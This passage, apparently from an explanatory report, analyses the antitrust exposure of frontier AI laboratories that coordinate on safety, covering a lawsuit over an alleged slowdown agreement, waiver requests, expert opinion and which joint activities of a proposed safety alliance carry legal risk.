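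The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding among themselves "that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

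To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and much of the conduct they cite took place in public. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct but wrote that "the details need working through", according to ETV Bharat. Companies can praise the same idea without agreeing to do anything, and Hassabis's comment suggests they had not settled any terms. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But the staff were asking for government support, which the plaintiffs say they accept.

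A private agreement would be harder to defend. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a bare agreement between competitors to limit output is automatically illegal, and that a good motive is unlikely to change that. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court instead weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. A promise to slow down together could be automatically illegal, whereas a court would probably weigh the benefits and harms of joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

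Safety is a weaker defence against antitrust claims than it may sound. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. If AI companies agreed to slow down and cited safety as the reason, they would be making a similar argument.

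### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety. The two disagree less than they appear to, because Amodei's plan went beyond talking. Holland & Knight describes a stage of the plan in which companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. A model that showed a dangerous ability would have to meet certain standards before its developer continued, and the companies might also limit the computing power used for training. Current law may well allow the conversations but forbid those limits.

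Critics suspected that the companies wanted more than they admitted. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies also questioned whether the exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

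Officials thought the companies could do a good deal under existing antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said competition law did not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller agreed that companies had more room than the debate suggested.

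Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November rejected a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another favored regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. Only one or so was open to an exemption. The Chamber does not name the experts, so readers cannot check whether any of them advises an AI company.

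The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department would challenge a planned arrangement. SAFA's founders could submit their charter before the launch. They would get a clearer answer than a general policy could give and would have to decide which powers they wanted.

### What an alliance can enforce

A favourable letter would not stop customers from suing. Agency guidance covers only what the agency will do, though courts may find it persuasive. If ten million subscribers paid $20 a month and a jury found that an agreement made a year's service worth 5% less, their loss would be $120 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $360 million. A 10% chance of losing such a case would give the companies an expected cost of $36 million, more than three times the initial size of the Frontier Model Forum's research fund.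 Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that this kind of risk could deter companies even from cooperation that clearly helps the public.

The risk depends heavily on what members do together.

| Joint activity | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks and defences | Low | It resembles the exchange of technical warnings about cyberattacks that American agencies endorsed in 2014 |
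| Testing models or accrediting auditors | Usually manageable | Officials accept joint testing, but strict entry rules could shut out rivals |
| Agreeing on release dates or limits on training | High | A court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Fining a member for releasing a model early | High | The fine would enforce such a limit |

The Frontier Model Forum already carries out the activities with the least legal risk, and the greater risk of the others may partly explain why it has not tried them. The riskiest include those that would matter most in an emergency, such as coordinating a slowdown. A private SAFA could hardly do that under current law, though Hassabis hoped his standards body would. It could still fine a member for refusing an inspection, because a duty to admit auditors does not limit what the member sells.

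Expelling a member also becomes riskier as membership grows more valuable. If hospitals and banks bought AI only from SAFA members, a company that SAFA expelled or rejected could claim that its rivals had conspired to keep it out of the market. Clear criteria, an independent panel and a right of appeal would help SAFA defend itself and make its decisions fairer.

Government supervision would ease the problem further. FINRA can bar a stockbroker from the industry because federal law backs it. Without such backing, SAFA will probably have to rely on publicity. It could announce that a model had failed its tests and leave the developer to decide alone whether to release the model. Customers, insurers and state attorneys general could then act on the result without an agreement among the laboratories.
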